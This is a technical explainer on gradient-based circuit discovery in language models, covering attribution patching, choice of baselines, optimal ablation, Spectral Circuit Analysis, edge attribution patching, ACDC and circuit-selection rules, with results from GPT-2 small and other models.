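One can average attribution scores over prompt pairs with or without their signs. Syed and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value for each pair and then average. Suppose a head raises the metric by 1 on half the pairs and lowers it by 1 on the rest. Its signed average is zero, so a search using signed averages would miss it. Kramár and colleagues found that such cancellation is frequent across indirect-object sentences.

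However, they define the true contribution in the opposite order, as the absolute value of the average patching effect. By that definition, the head in this example contributes nothing, so its high estimated score is a false positive. Taking absolute values also removes the signs that distinguish name movers from negative name movers.

Patching an MLP neuron before its non-linear function has the same effect on the output as patching it after. The estimates differ, however, because an estimate made before the function also relies on a linear approximation of that function. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the neuron's value after the function.

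The metric also affects the accuracy of the estimate, because a logit difference is linear in the final logits, whereas a probability adds another nonlinear step. Kramár and colleagues used the negative log probability of the correct token and noted that the logit difference might make the estimate look better. But when they compared rankings under three metrics in Pythia-12B, they found little sign that the choice mattered.

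### What Nanda found in GPT-2 small

Nanda compared the estimate with real patching on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. His two prompts differed only in the second mention of a name, and the metric was the logit difference between the names. He restored clean activations in the corrupted run, first in large pieces of the network and then in smaller ones, and plotted the measured effects against the estimates.

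The two agreed well for most components: the outputs of the attention layers, every MLP layer except the first, individual heads, and the queries, keys, values and attention weights inside a head. Scoring each head at each position gave similar results, and the scores recovered the broad outline of the circuit.

The estimate was poor for the first MLP layer and for the residual stream, where one patch replaces everything accumulated at a position up to that layer. A map of the residual-stream estimates still showed roughly where information travels, but the values were far off. Nanda thought that the first MLP layer in GPT-2 small works largely as an extension of the token encoding. There are about 50,000 possible tokens and nothing meaningful between them, so he saw little reason to expect sensible states along a straight line from "John" to "Mary".

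The backup heads, which take over when a name mover is missing, were another exception. They adjust their attention non-linearly, and the adjustments cancel out over the full patch, but the slope is steep at the starting point. The estimate therefore marks these heads as important even though patching them has almost no effect. Nanda thought this might be useful, since it reveals redundant heads that patching would hide. The estimate still mispredicts the patch's effect, and he noted that even the predicted direction may be wrong.

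All this evidence comes from scatter plots for one task in one small model, and Nanda called the project somewhat incomplete. It shows that the estimate can work well on a circuit made mostly of attention heads. Nanda speculated that in other circuits it would work well near the end of the circuit and for moderate changes, such as an attention weight going from 0.3 to 0.7, but poorly if the circuit depends heavily on MLPs. His warning about MLPs may have been too broad, because Kramár and colleagues later recommended the plain estimate for ranking single MLP neurons over a set of prompts.

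### Normalisation and large patches

Nanda was most surprised by the failure on the residual stream near the last layer. He had expected the estimate to be almost perfect there, because little follows except a matrix multiplication, which is linear. The cause was layer normalisation, which rescales the stream to a standard length before each layer and before the final matrix, while keeping its direction.

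To see what goes wrong, suppose the stream holds only two numbers, the model rescales them as a vector to length 1, and the metric is then the second number minus the first. The corrupted state is (1, 0) and the clean state is (0, 1), so patching raises the metric from −1 to 1, an effect of 2.

At (1, 0), the slope for the first number is zero, because changing a vector's length without changing its direction has no effect after rescaling. The slope for the second number is 1. The estimate is therefore (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, which is half the true effect because it leaves out the effect of removing the old content.

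A single head rarely causes this problem. Its output is usually a small part of the stream and nearly perpendicular to the rest, as unrelated vectors with hundreds of dimensions usually are. A change in that direction barely alters the stream's length, so the slope in that direction is about what it would be without normalisation.

For large patches, Nanda suggested treating the length as a constant in the backward pass. This changes the slopes in the example to −1 and 1 and makes the estimate exactly 2. He considered this sound as long as the model does not use normalisation as part of its computation. Kramár and colleagues analysed the geometry and found that the fix helps when the two states have equal length or point more than 60° apart, but often makes the estimate worse when they are close together. They did not test the fix in a language model.

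### Explore with the estimate, confirm by patching

Nanda proposed attribution patching as a way to find candidates, not as a replacement for experiments. He wanted researchers to patch the top-scoring candidates, then put the resulting hypothesis through stricter tests such as causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing replaces every activation that should not matter if the hypothesis is correct and checks whether the behaviour persists.

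The most serious errors under this plan are false negatives, which are important components with low scores. A false positive wastes one patch, but a component left off the shortlist is never patched, so the mistake goes unnoticed. With 500 prompt pairs, patching only the 100 top-scoring neurons of GPT-2 small takes 50,000 runs instead of more than 15 million. Kramár and colleagues' method also includes patching the top-scoring components, a step they call verification.

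Nanda argued that the estimate's false negatives mostly occur where patching fails too. If a behaviour depends on two features together, for example, restoring only one has no effect under either method. But his own discussion of saturation contains a counterexample. An attention weight close to zero has almost no slope, so the estimate predicts no effect, even though a patch can push the weight close to one and change the answer completely.

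The error can also be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the estimate's error on test prompts in GPT-2. Agreement with exact patching on most components is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is right for any particular one, so a researcher who plans to make a claim about a head should patch that head.

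### Why gradients came back

Attribution patching gives a gradient-based score that predicts the result of a specific intervention. Researchers can check any score by making the corresponding patch, so they can search with gradients and still base their conclusions on interventions.

The speed of attribution patching mattered more as researchers moved from heads to neurons, learned features and edges, and to larger models. Searching in stages further multiplies the number of patched runs needed, because removing some components may change the effects of all the rest. The gradients change too, but recomputing them takes one more backward pass instead of thousands of patched runs.

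In 2026, Zhang and Wang described attribution patching as a standard tool for automated circuit discovery and for tracing circuits in large models. They wrote that researchers use low-compute approximations across the whole network, then run direct interventions only on a short list of candidates, much as Nanda had advised.

The estimate also tends to be most accurate for heads and neurons, which take the most compute to patch because there are so many of them. Each makes only a small change to the residual stream, so a linear approximation is often good. Whole layers and residual-stream states make large changes that a gradient predicts badly, but there are few of them. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend gradient estimates for small components and ordinary patching for layers, unless a long prompt makes even the layers too numerous to patch.

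## What a component is compared with: zero, an average or a contrasting prompt

Activation × gradient and attribution patching differ only in the baseline, the value with which they compare a component's activation. If $a$ is the activation on the prompt being run, $g$ the gradient of the metric at that point and $b$ the baseline, both scores are, apart from the sign,

$$(a - b)\cdot g$$

with $b = 0$ for the first and $b$ taken from a corrupted prompt for the second. Two researchers with the same model, prompt and gradient can therefore rank the same heads differently because they chose different baselines.

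### What each baseline asks

| Baseline | Question | What it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if the component wrote nothing? | Gives credit for output that is the same on every prompt, and may put later layers in a state they never met in training |
| Average over a dataset | What does the output on this prompt add to the usual output? | Hides whatever is constant across the dataset |
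| Output on a random prompt | What if the component behaved as it does on some other prompt? | Mixes the loss of the right information with the arrival of wrong information |
| Output on a corrupted prompt | Does the component carry the difference between these two prompts? | Hides everything the two prompts have in common |
| Optimal constant | How well could the model do if the component carried no information about the prompt? | Hides constant output, and takes an optimisation to find |

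When the baseline is an average, the score also depends on the dataset used to compute it. Averaging over indirect-object sentences removes from the score whatever a head does on all of them, such as marking a token as a name, while averaging over ordinary text leaves that contribution in.

A first-order estimate is linear in the replacement activation $b$, so averaging the signed scores over many random prompts gives exactly the score for the average activation. Actually replacing the activation with its average can have a very different effect from replacing it with activations from random prompts and averaging the results, because the network's output can be non-linear in $b$.

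### A head that does the same work on both prompts

In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", previous token head 4.11 copies information about the first "John" to "went", and the induction heads use it at the second "John".

Suppose the head's output at "went" consists of two numbers. The first identifies the name, and the second records that the previous token was a name at all. On this prompt the output is (2, 1), and the slopes of the logit difference are (0.5, 0.3). With these invented numbers, the scores are:

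| Baseline | Output at "went" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 1.3 |
| Average over sentences with many different names | (0, 1) | 1.0 |
| A prompt with other names throughout | (−1, 1) | 1.5 |
| A prompt with only the second "John" changed to "Mary" | (2, 1) | 0 |

The last score is zero whatever the slopes are, because the two prompts do not differ until after "went". The zero is also a correct prediction, since patching in the same output changes nothing. But anyone who read it as "head 4.11 is unimportant" would be wrong. The head prepares information about both names on both prompts, and the induction heads look up whichever name comes next. (Added up over all positions, its score need not be zero, because its outputs after the second name can differ.)

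Changing all the names reveals this part of the head's work. In this example, however, only the comparison with zero reveals the second number in the output, which marks a name of any kind.

### Optimal ablation

Replacing a component's activation with zero or its average is convenient, but it may do more than remove the component's information. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can damage a prediction. Deletion removes information the model needed, while spoofing inserts misleading information, so that later layers treat the prompt as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. They argue that a measure of importance should capture deletion and minimize spoofing.

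They therefore replace the activation of component $n$ with the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_b\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, L\big(\mathcal{M}(x \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow b)),\, \mathcal{M}(x)\big)$$

The loss $L$ measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the full model's, averaged over the prompts of the task. In practice Li and Janson start from the average activation and improve it by gradient descent. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower loss than the constant that minimizes $L$, because drawing replacements at random gives an average of the losses for individual constants.

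Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using indirect-object sentences. For the contrasting prompts, they replaced the names with random ones.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with the contrasting prompt | Loss from the optimal constant as a share of the loss from this replacement (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Output on a random prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
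| Average | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Average over contrasting prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Output on a contrasting prompt | 1 | 88.9% |

For the typical component, setting the output to zero did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the best constant. Both remove all information about the prompt, so most of the damage from zeroing was avoidable. Even if activation × gradient predicted the effect of zeroing perfectly, its ranking of components on this test would agree only moderately with a ranking from contrasting prompts.

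The correlations don't show that the optimal constant is the right baseline, because they use the contrasting prompt as the reference, and that baseline is also a choice. Optimal ablation, like a contrasting prompt, also misses what a component contributes equally to every prompt. If a component produces the same output on every prompt of the task, the optimal constant is that output, so the component's measured importance is zero however much the model relies on it.

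Optimal ablation is also awkward to combine with gradients. The loss above is lowest when the component is left unchanged, so its gradient there is zero and a first-order estimate predicts no effect for any component. One would have to use another metric or take the gradient at a different point. The best constant for one component also depends on which others are ablated. Li and Janson considered finding new constants for every candidate circuit intractable, so for attribution patching on edges they searched with contrasting prompts and used optimal constants only to evaluate the result. The type of ablation also affects how methods score on benchmarks.

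### Spectral Circuit Analysis: paraphrases in place of a contrast

A contrasting prompt takes work to design because it has to match the original almost token for token while removing exactly the relevant information. Li and Janson point out that for some tasks no suitable pair may exist. Some recent methods, such as an unpaired form of relevance patching for neurons, don't use a second prompt.

The most elaborate of these for attention heads is Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, base on the idea that rewording a prompt should leave the gradients that matter for the task mostly unchanged. It scores 168 units in GPT-2 small: the 144 heads, each represented by its value and output matrices, and the two weight matrices of each MLP layer. The steps are:

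1. Take 100 examples of a task and write five paraphrases of each. Run a backward pass for every paraphrase and store the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights. Average the five gradients for each example.
2. Divide the weights into 24 blocks, one for the attention heads and one for the MLP matrices in each layer. Within each block, apply singular value decomposition to the 100 averaged gradients. This finds a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the gradients' total squared size each accounts for. Keep the smallest number of directions that together account for 95%.
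3. Give each unit a share of its block's directions, according to how heavily they involve the unit's weights, and multiply the share by a measure of how consistent the block's gradients are.

For unit $u$ in block $B$, the score is

$$I(u) = \Big\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\bar g_i}{\|\bar g_i\|}\Big\| \times \frac{\|U_u\|^2}{d_u}$$

$\bar g_i$ is the averaged gradient for example $i$ within the block, and $N$ is the number of examples. $U_u$ is the part of the retained directions that falls on the unit's weights, and $d_u$ is the number of those weights. The first factor is 1 if all examples produce gradients in the same direction and small if the directions cancel out. Dividing by $d_u$ keeps matrices from scoring high merely because they are large.

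These are gradients with respect to weights, whereas attribution patching uses gradients with respect to activations. The two are related. If a matrix computes $y = Wx$ and $g$ is the slope at its output, the gradient for the weight $W_{ij}$ is $g_i x_j$. Multiplying by the weights and adding up gives

$$\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\, g_i x_j = \sum_i g_i y_i$$

which is activation × gradient for the output. SCA leaves out the multiplication by the weights. Its score therefore reflects how the loss would respond if the weights changed, which may differ from what the unit contributes now. If a head's output matrix were all zeros, the head would write nothing to the residual stream, yet that matrix could still have a large gradient. The scores also can't be negative, so a name mover and a negative name mover look alike.

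### How well SCA's rankings hold up

Zhang and colleagues tested SCA on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, an open model of the same shape. The tasks included indirect object identification, completing a range of years or prices, recalling facts about countries and people, choosing pronouns, naming the colours of objects, and making verbs agree with their subjects. They compared SCA with edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores edges, and EAP-IG, which averages the gradient along a path between the two prompts. To score a head with either of these methods, they added up the absolute scores of its edges.

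To compare the rankings, they patched the top-ranked heads with corrupted activations, an intervention SCA avoids when computing its scores, and measured how quickly the behaviour disappeared. One of their formulas describes the opposite test, restoring clean activations, which can give a different result. In GPT-2 small, SCA was close to EAP and EAP-IG on most tasks, and on four it did better within the first ten heads. On gendered pronouns, price ranges and professions, it needed about 20 to 40 heads to disrupt the behaviour as much as EAP-IG did with 5 to 15. In Pythia-160M, SCA performed comparably on six tasks and was slower or noisier on four. The two number-range tasks were not useful for comparing methods in that model because the results were unstable even for random rankings.

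The result on indirect object identification is the easiest to interpret, because Wang and colleagues had already described a 26-head circuit for the task. All ten of SCA's top-ranked heads belong to that circuit, as do EAP-IG's top ten. In a separate test over three random seeds, 93% of SCA's top ten belonged to it. SCA did worse further down the ranking, and its average precision was 0.694, against 0.86 to 0.89 for the EAP methods. Average precision would be 1 if all 26 heads came first and about 0.18 if the order were random. SCA ranked the name movers higher than EAP-IG did, but it missed induction and duplicate token heads that EAP found. Dropping the contrast therefore made the early, preparatory part of this circuit harder to find.

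SCA may be better at finding heads that many tasks share, which a matched pair of prompts could easily hide. Zhang and colleagues compared the retained directions across tasks and identified nine heads in the first three layers of GPT-2 small that were common to most tasks. When they restricted the residual stream to directions derived from these heads, the logit difference rose on all twelve tasks. The finding did not carry over to Pythia-160M. The nine shared heads there lay in later layers and had a sizeable effect only on two gender tasks, and a random set of units did even better on those two.

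It is also unclear how much the paraphrases contribute. Averaging over more of them should remove more of the noise from wording, but on the indirect-object task, average precision was 0.677 with two paraphrases and 0.651 with fifteen. The difference is small, so the method evidently isn't sensitive to the number of paraphrases, but this gives little support to the idea that the ranking is good because it averages over wordings.

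### Two uses on attention heads

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also returns to activation × gradient, using it to choose which heads to modify. The goal is for language models to follow the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, when a user's message contradicts it. The method identifies heads through which the user's instruction contributes more to the next token than the system's does. In those heads, it amplifies information from the system's instruction and weakens information from the user's.

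They usually measured each head's contribution by direct logit attribution, which multiplies what the head writes by the output vector for the predicted token and ignores later layers. Alternatively, they multiplied what the head writes by the gradient of that token's log probability, which includes the routes through later layers. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then followed the system prompt in four versions of a test with conflicting instructions.

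| Heads modified | Obeyed the system prompt | Degenerate, repetitive output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6–10.8% | not reported |
| Chosen by direct logit attribution | 79.2–85.6% | 0.02% |
| Chosen by activation × gradient | 78.9–86.2% | 0.02% |
| All | 80.6–86.3% | 0.29% |
| A random half | 58.6–69.2% | 0.35% |
| Those that direct logit attribution did not choose | 5.4–16.2% | 0.38% |

The gradient made almost no difference, and Zeng and colleagues prefer direct logit attribution because it requires less computation. The test can't distinguish the two scores very well, though, since modifying every head works just as well by the main measure. It does show that both scores can leave out heads that only add side effects. The difference should be larger in the indirect-object circuit, because the S-inhibition heads act mostly through later heads. The contrast here is between two parts of the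 same prompt rather than between two prompts.

Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, looked for heads that could help a translation model use earlier sentences, for instance to choose the gender of a pronoun. They took the gradient with respect to a single attention weight, such as the one from the pronoun to the noun it refers to. They did not multiply the gradient by the weight, because they wanted to know what would happen if the head attended more, rather than if that attention were removed. To check the scores, they forced the attention to 0.99 and measured how often the model preferred the right translation to a wrong one.

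Whether this worked depended heavily on the loss. With the ordinary training loss, which is based only on the probability of the right word, average precision for finding the helpful cases was below 0.04 in six of seven settings. It was between 0.45 and 0.68 in all seven with a loss that compares the right word with the wrong ones. So a gradient method that uses no contrasting prompt can still need a contrasting answer in its loss. SCA's losses also use contrasting answers, since they are differences in logits or probabilities between right and wrong answers.

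Maka and colleagues also found that on single examples the gradient could change sign as the attention rose from 0.01 to 0.99, while the average over the dataset was more regular. They used the scores only to select the top 3% of cases, then tested those by changing the attention. This saved more than 96% of the computation. When they repeated the check on indirect-object sentences in EuroLLM 1.7B, a multilingual model, the top 3% contained all 37 cases in which forcing the attention changed the logit difference by more than 0.60.

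### Whether to drop the contrast

The best reason to drop the contrasting prompt is that many behaviours don't have a natural one. Swapping a name in a template is easy, but it is much less clear how to corrupt a long conversation or a piece of advice. A poorly matched prompt distorts the scores, because every accidental difference in wording affects them.

The argument that SCA saves computation is weaker, since attribution patching already needs so little. SCA takes 500 forward and backward passes per task and about 50 GB of main memory for GPT-2 small, because it has to store gradients for 84 million weights. It saves some of the work of writing matched pairs, but the paraphrase templates take work too. An AI model drafted them, they had to satisfy five rules, such as keeping the last token and avoiding words that give away the answer, and Zhang and colleagues inspected each one by hand.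 They also needed corrupted prompts for the evaluation. Their main comparisons measure how well a ranking predicts patching, not whether it changes less than EAP's when someone rewords the prompts.

The main argument for keeping a contrasting prompt is that each score then predicts the result of a particular patch. SCA scores don't predict patch results, so researchers can test only how the scores rank the units. Zhang and colleagues present SCA as a complement to contrasting prompts and suggest using its results to decide what to patch.

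A score computed against zero or an average needs no second prompt and still has a definite meaning, because it predicts the result of ablating the component. Ablation is a cruder experiment than substituting activations from a matched prompt, but it is legitimate and may be the best available when no such prompt exists.

When a matched prompt exists, there is little reason to use only one baseline. If the gradient comes from the clean prompt, a single backward pass is enough to compute scores against zero, the average and the corrupted prompt, with one more multiplication for each extra comparison. A head like 4.11, which has a high score against zero and none against a prompt with a changed name, may do work that both prompts require. The researcher can test this by ablating the head or by patching in its activation from a prompt with different names throughout.

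## Scoring edges and selecting a circuit

A head's score measures its total effect on the metric through all later components. A circuit also includes the connections between components, so finding one requires knowing which of those later components matter. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the attribution-patching estimate to each edge separately. This produces thousands of scores, and the several methods for selecting a circuit from them give different results.

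### One score per edge

Patching the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ means changing only what $v$ receives from $u$. Component $v$ gets $u$'s corrupted output, every other component still gets the clean one, and everything after $v$ recomputes. EAP estimates the effect as

$$s_{u \to v} = (u_{\text{corr}} - u_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}$$

where $x_v$ is the input to $v$ and the gradient comes from the clean prompt. The gradient at the receiving end is enough because $x_v$ is a sum of the outputs of earlier components. Raising $u$'s contribution by one unit raises the sum by one unit, so every edge into $v$ has the same slope. An ordinary backward pass already computes that slope, so EAP needs no more passes than attribution patching on components. It then multiplies each sender's change by each receiver's slope.

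A head has separate query, key and value inputs, and each has its own incoming edges. Counted this way, GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges but only 156 heads and MLP layers.

The signed scores of all the edges leaving a component add up to the component's attribution score. Suppose corrupting the prompt lowers a head's output by 1, and two later heads read this output with slopes of 3 and −2. The edge scores are −3 and +2, so the component's score is −1. A head that feeds both a name mover and a negative name mover could therefore look unimportant. Edge scores also show whether a head acts on a name mover's query, as the S-inhibition heads do, or on its key or value. However, they do not separate every route, because the score for $u \to v$ combines all the ways $v$ affects the output.

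### ACDC: testing edges by patching

EAP was a response to a slower method, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, designed to automate the patching experiments that researchers had been doing by hand. It works backward from the output:

1. Start with every edge in the circuit.
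2. Go through the components from last to first, beginning with the output.
3. For each edge into the current component, switch the edge to its value on the corrupted prompt. Measure how far the predictions move from the full model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
4. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold $\tau$, leave the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.

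EAP estimates each edge's effect with all other edges intact, while ACDC measures it with all previously removed edges still corrupted. ACDC's result can therefore depend on the order in which it tests edges. In a two-layer model that continues repeated sequences, Conmy and colleagues got better circuits when they tested heads in increasing order of index.

One ACDC run on the indirect-object task, with 50 prompts and without separating queries, keys and values, took eight minutes on an A100 GPU. It returned nine heads, all in the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. Some larger runs, which kept more than a tenth of the edges, took several hours.

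### The 2023 comparisons

Both papers tested their methods on circuits that other researchers had already found by hand. Three tasks appear in both:

- **Indirect objects:** GPT-2 small chooses the right name.
- **Greater-than:** GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17.
- **Docstring:** a four-layer model without MLPs predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

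The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is roughly the chance that a method ranks an edge from the circuit found by hand above an edge outside it. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one about 0.5.

Conmy and colleagues had already included a gradient method in their comparison. They adapted Michel and colleagues' score for attention heads to use corrupted activations and extended it to other components. The resulting method is attribution patching with absolute values and rescaling by layer. To compare this method with ACDC, they counted all the edges between the components that the gradient method kept.

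| Task | Metric | ACDC | Component-level gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.789 |
| Indirect objects | Logit difference | 0.589 | 0.836 |
| Greater-than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.693 |
| Greater-than | Probability difference | 0.461 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.805 |
| Docstring | Logit difference | 0.972 | 0.821 |

ACDC did better than the gradient score on all three tasks with KL divergence, but the gradient score did better on two of them with the task's own metric. The gradient score's results with KL divergence are hard to interpret because KL divergence, like the loss in optimal ablation, has zero gradient before any patch. Syed and colleagues therefore used only the task metrics for EAP.

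Conmy, who also worked on the EAP paper, suggested scoring edges instead of components. Syed and colleagues found that this method, EAP, outperformed ACDC overall. EAP had the highest AUC on the indirect object and greater-than tasks, while ACDC with KL divergence did better on the docstring task.

EAP did well even though its estimates were inaccurate. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues compared them with the effects of actually patching each edge and found an $R^2$ of only 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531. This slope equals the correlation (here 0.52) multiplied by the ratio of the two quantities' standard deviations, so the estimates and the measured effects must have almost the same spread. The low slope therefore reflects poor agreement about individual edges more than a general exaggeration, although Syed and colleagues took it to mean that EAP overstates effects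 by about a factor of two. Some of the worst errors were on edges that carry the token and position embeddings into the keys of later heads.

Poor estimates can still produce a useful ranking if the important edges rank highest. On the indirect-object task, only six edges outside the hand-found circuit had scores larger than 0.25 in absolute value. Syed and colleagues also ran ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept for the docstring task. This recovered the known circuit better than EAP alone, and they recommended running EAP first and then ACDC.

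These comparisons have serious limits, which both papers acknowledge in part:

- **Untested edges in the reference circuits.** For indirect objects, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next, along with the MLPs, for a total of 1,041 edges. The researchers who described the docstring circuit had named its likely edges but had no software to test them.
- **Overlap does not measure whether a circuit works.** The 37-edge docstring circuit had a mean logit difference of −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so on average it preferred a wrong name. A 98-edge circuit that ACDC found by optimising the logit difference reached 0.32.
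- **A high AUC can hide many errors.** The indirect-object circuit contains about 3% of the edges in GPT-2 small. A method that wrongly admitted 5% of the rest would add nearly 1,600 edges, more than the whole circuit, with only a small loss of AUC.

Conmy and colleagues also shuffled a model's weights so that it could no longer continue repeated sequences, then searched it for a circuit that did. The gradient score still seemed to find one when the baseline was zero, which suggests that it is somewhat prone to finding circuits that do not exist. In their course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) call ACDC's results relatively poor and attribute its influence mainly to the idea that circuit discovery can be automated and checked against known circuits. Later benchmarks have moved away from using overlap with hand-found circuits as the main test.

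### From scores to a circuit

The simplest rule, and the one in EAP, is to sort the edges by absolute score and keep the top $n$. A greedy search instead starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. The following invented example shows how much the rule can matter. The network is linear, the scores are exact, and positive scores support the right answer:

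| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| A → B | +5 |
| D → B | −4 |
| C → output | +2 |
| B → output | +1 |

A, C and D read the prompt directly. The full model's metric is 3 higher on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one. The next table shows how much of this difference each circuit keeps with all other edges corrupted:

| Edges allowed | Top $n$ by absolute score | Greedy search by absolute score |
|---|---|---|
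| 2 | A → B and D → B: 0 | C → output and B → output: 2 |
| 3 | adds C → output: 2 | adds A → B: 7 |
| 4 | all edges: 3 | all edges: 3 |

With two edges, the top-$n$ circuit contains the edges with the two largest scores but has no effect, because it includes no edge out of B. The greedy search guarantees a route to the output, but it finds A → B late because B → output has a small score. With three edges, the greedy circuit has more than twice the full model's effect, because it includes the edge that supports the answer but not the one that opposes it.

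**Signed or absolute scores.** Selecting only edges that support the answer makes this kind of overshoot more likely. In Syed and colleagues' results for indirect objects, corrupting an edge out of a name mover lowered the estimated logit difference by 0.09 on average, while corrupting an edge out of a negative name mover raised it by 0.31. A search that keeps only supporting edges will leave out most of the negative name movers' connections. The resulting circuit may perform the task better than the model and so describe the model poorly. When Conmy and colleagues used search methods to optimise the logit difference directly, some small circuits reached logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. ACDC never found the negative name movers with that metric, and with KL divergence it found them only at very low thresholds.

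Signed values can work better than absolute values when effects are measured one after another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes ACDC as removing edges whose absolute effect on the task metric is below the threshold. When Conmy and colleagues tried a rule of this kind on the indirect-object task, it recovered the known circuit less well than KL divergence or even the signed logit difference.

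**Disconnected parts.** Removing an edge with no route to the output is harmless because the edge cannot affect the metric. Removing an edge with no route from the input is also harmless if excluded edges carry corrupted activations, because a component that receives only corrupted inputs produces its corrupted output. If excluded edges carry zeros or averages instead, such a component may still affect the rest of the circuit, so deleting it can change the result. Removing disconnected edges also changes the edge count. If a method is allowed 200 edges and 60 of them are disconnected, its circuit has only 140 edges after they are removed.

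There is no natural score cutoff for deciding a circuit's size. Syed and colleagues drew their example circuits with thresholds of 0.009 for greater-than, 0.077 for indirect objects and 0.244 for docstrings. These cannot be compared directly, because the first is a difference in probability and the others are differences in logits. With ACDC and KL divergence, a threshold of 0.095 gave a 34-edge docstring circuit with a divergence of 1.2 from the full model, and a threshold of 0.005 gave 258 edges and a divergence of 0.33. Both circuits are defensible, so reporting performance over a range of sizes is more informative than presenting one circuit as the answer.

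### When single scores do not add up

All of these rules choose a set of edges using scores for individual edges. This works if the edges' effects are additive, but often they are not. The table shows what happens in two simple cases when one or both inputs are set to zero.

| Output | Remove $a_1$ | Remove $a_2$ | Remove both | Gradient estimates for $a_1$, $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(a_1, a_2)$ at (1, 0.9) | −0.1 | 0 | −1 | −1, 0 |
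| $a_1 a_2$ at (1, 1) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1, −1 |

In the first case, $a_2$ is a backup for $a_1$. Removing either input alone has little or no effect, so a researcher who patches them one at a time might discard both. The gradient errs differently, giving $a_1$ full credit and $a_2$ none, because the slope at the starting point doesn't reflect that $a_2$ would take over if $a_1$ were removed. Intervening on $a_1$ activates the backup, so the measured effect is only −0.1. In the second case, the gradient correctly predicts the effect of each single removal, but these effects add up to −2, while removing both inputs changes the output by only −1.

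Measuring single effects accurately is therefore not enough. The name movers in GPT-2 small are a real case of the first kind, because the backup heads hide most of the effect of removing them. Nanda's gradient-based estimates did flag the name movers, so the gradient does not always miss such heads. Attention layers can also compensate internally when a single position loses influence.

Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer in which two heads feed an OR gate, so that either one is enough:

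$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$$

When both heads in the OR gate are on, the output is 1 and its gradient with respect to each head is zero, so the component-level gradient score found neither head. ACDC found one. It removed the first head it tested because the other kept the output at 1, and then it had to keep the second. EAP was reportedly no better at finding OR gates.

Recomputing the scores after each removal helps in the first case in the table. After $a_1$ is removed, the slope for $a_2$ becomes 1 and its estimated effect is −0.9. Adding the measured −0.1 for $a_1$ gives the joint effect of −1. But if $a_2$ is removed first, the whole effect is attributed to $a_1$ and none to $a_2$, so the result depends on the order of removal, as in ACDC.

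Another option is to search in both directions, once by inserting corrupted activations and once by restoring clean ones. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) divides connections into AND gates, which need all their inputs, OR gates, which need only one, and ADDER gates, whose inputs contribute separately. Inserting corrupted activations can miss inputs to OR gates, and restoring clean ones can miss inputs to AND gates, but either finds the inputs to ADDER gates. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) compares the two resulting circuits to distinguish the gate types, and reports that this adds little computation and works with many search algorithms.

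The goal of the search also affects which backups it finds. The smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour on its own needs only one input to each OR gate, so a search that rewards small, faithful circuits favours leaving out backup components. The smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour must include every input to an OR gate, but only one input to each AND gate.

### Searching over sets

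One could avoid adding up single scores by testing whole sets of components, but GPT-2 small has about 770 trillion possible sets of ten heads. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, use gradients to guide a search through such sets. They give each component $i$ a mask $m_i$ between 0 and 1 that mixes its ordinary activation with the one from a contrasting prompt:

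$$\bar h_i = (1 - m_i)\, f_i(\bar g_i) + m_i\, h'_i$$

Here $\bar g_i$ is the component's input in the altered run, $f_i$ is its ordinary computation and $h'_i$ is its activation on the contrasting prompt. A mask of 1 is a complete patch. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to minimise

$$\frac{1}{1 + \ell} + \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i (1 - m_i)$$

where $\ell$ is the joint effect on the metric. The second term favours small sets and the third pushes each mask towards 0 or 1. Yan and colleagues increase both penalties gradually, keep the components whose masks exceed 0.5, and stop once the set is small enough.

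When every mask is 0, the slope of $\ell$ with respect to $m_i$ equals the attribution-patching score. However, the search starts with the masks at 0.5 and recomputes the slopes as it goes. Each head's slope therefore depends on the current masks of the other heads, so the search can detect that two heads matter together.

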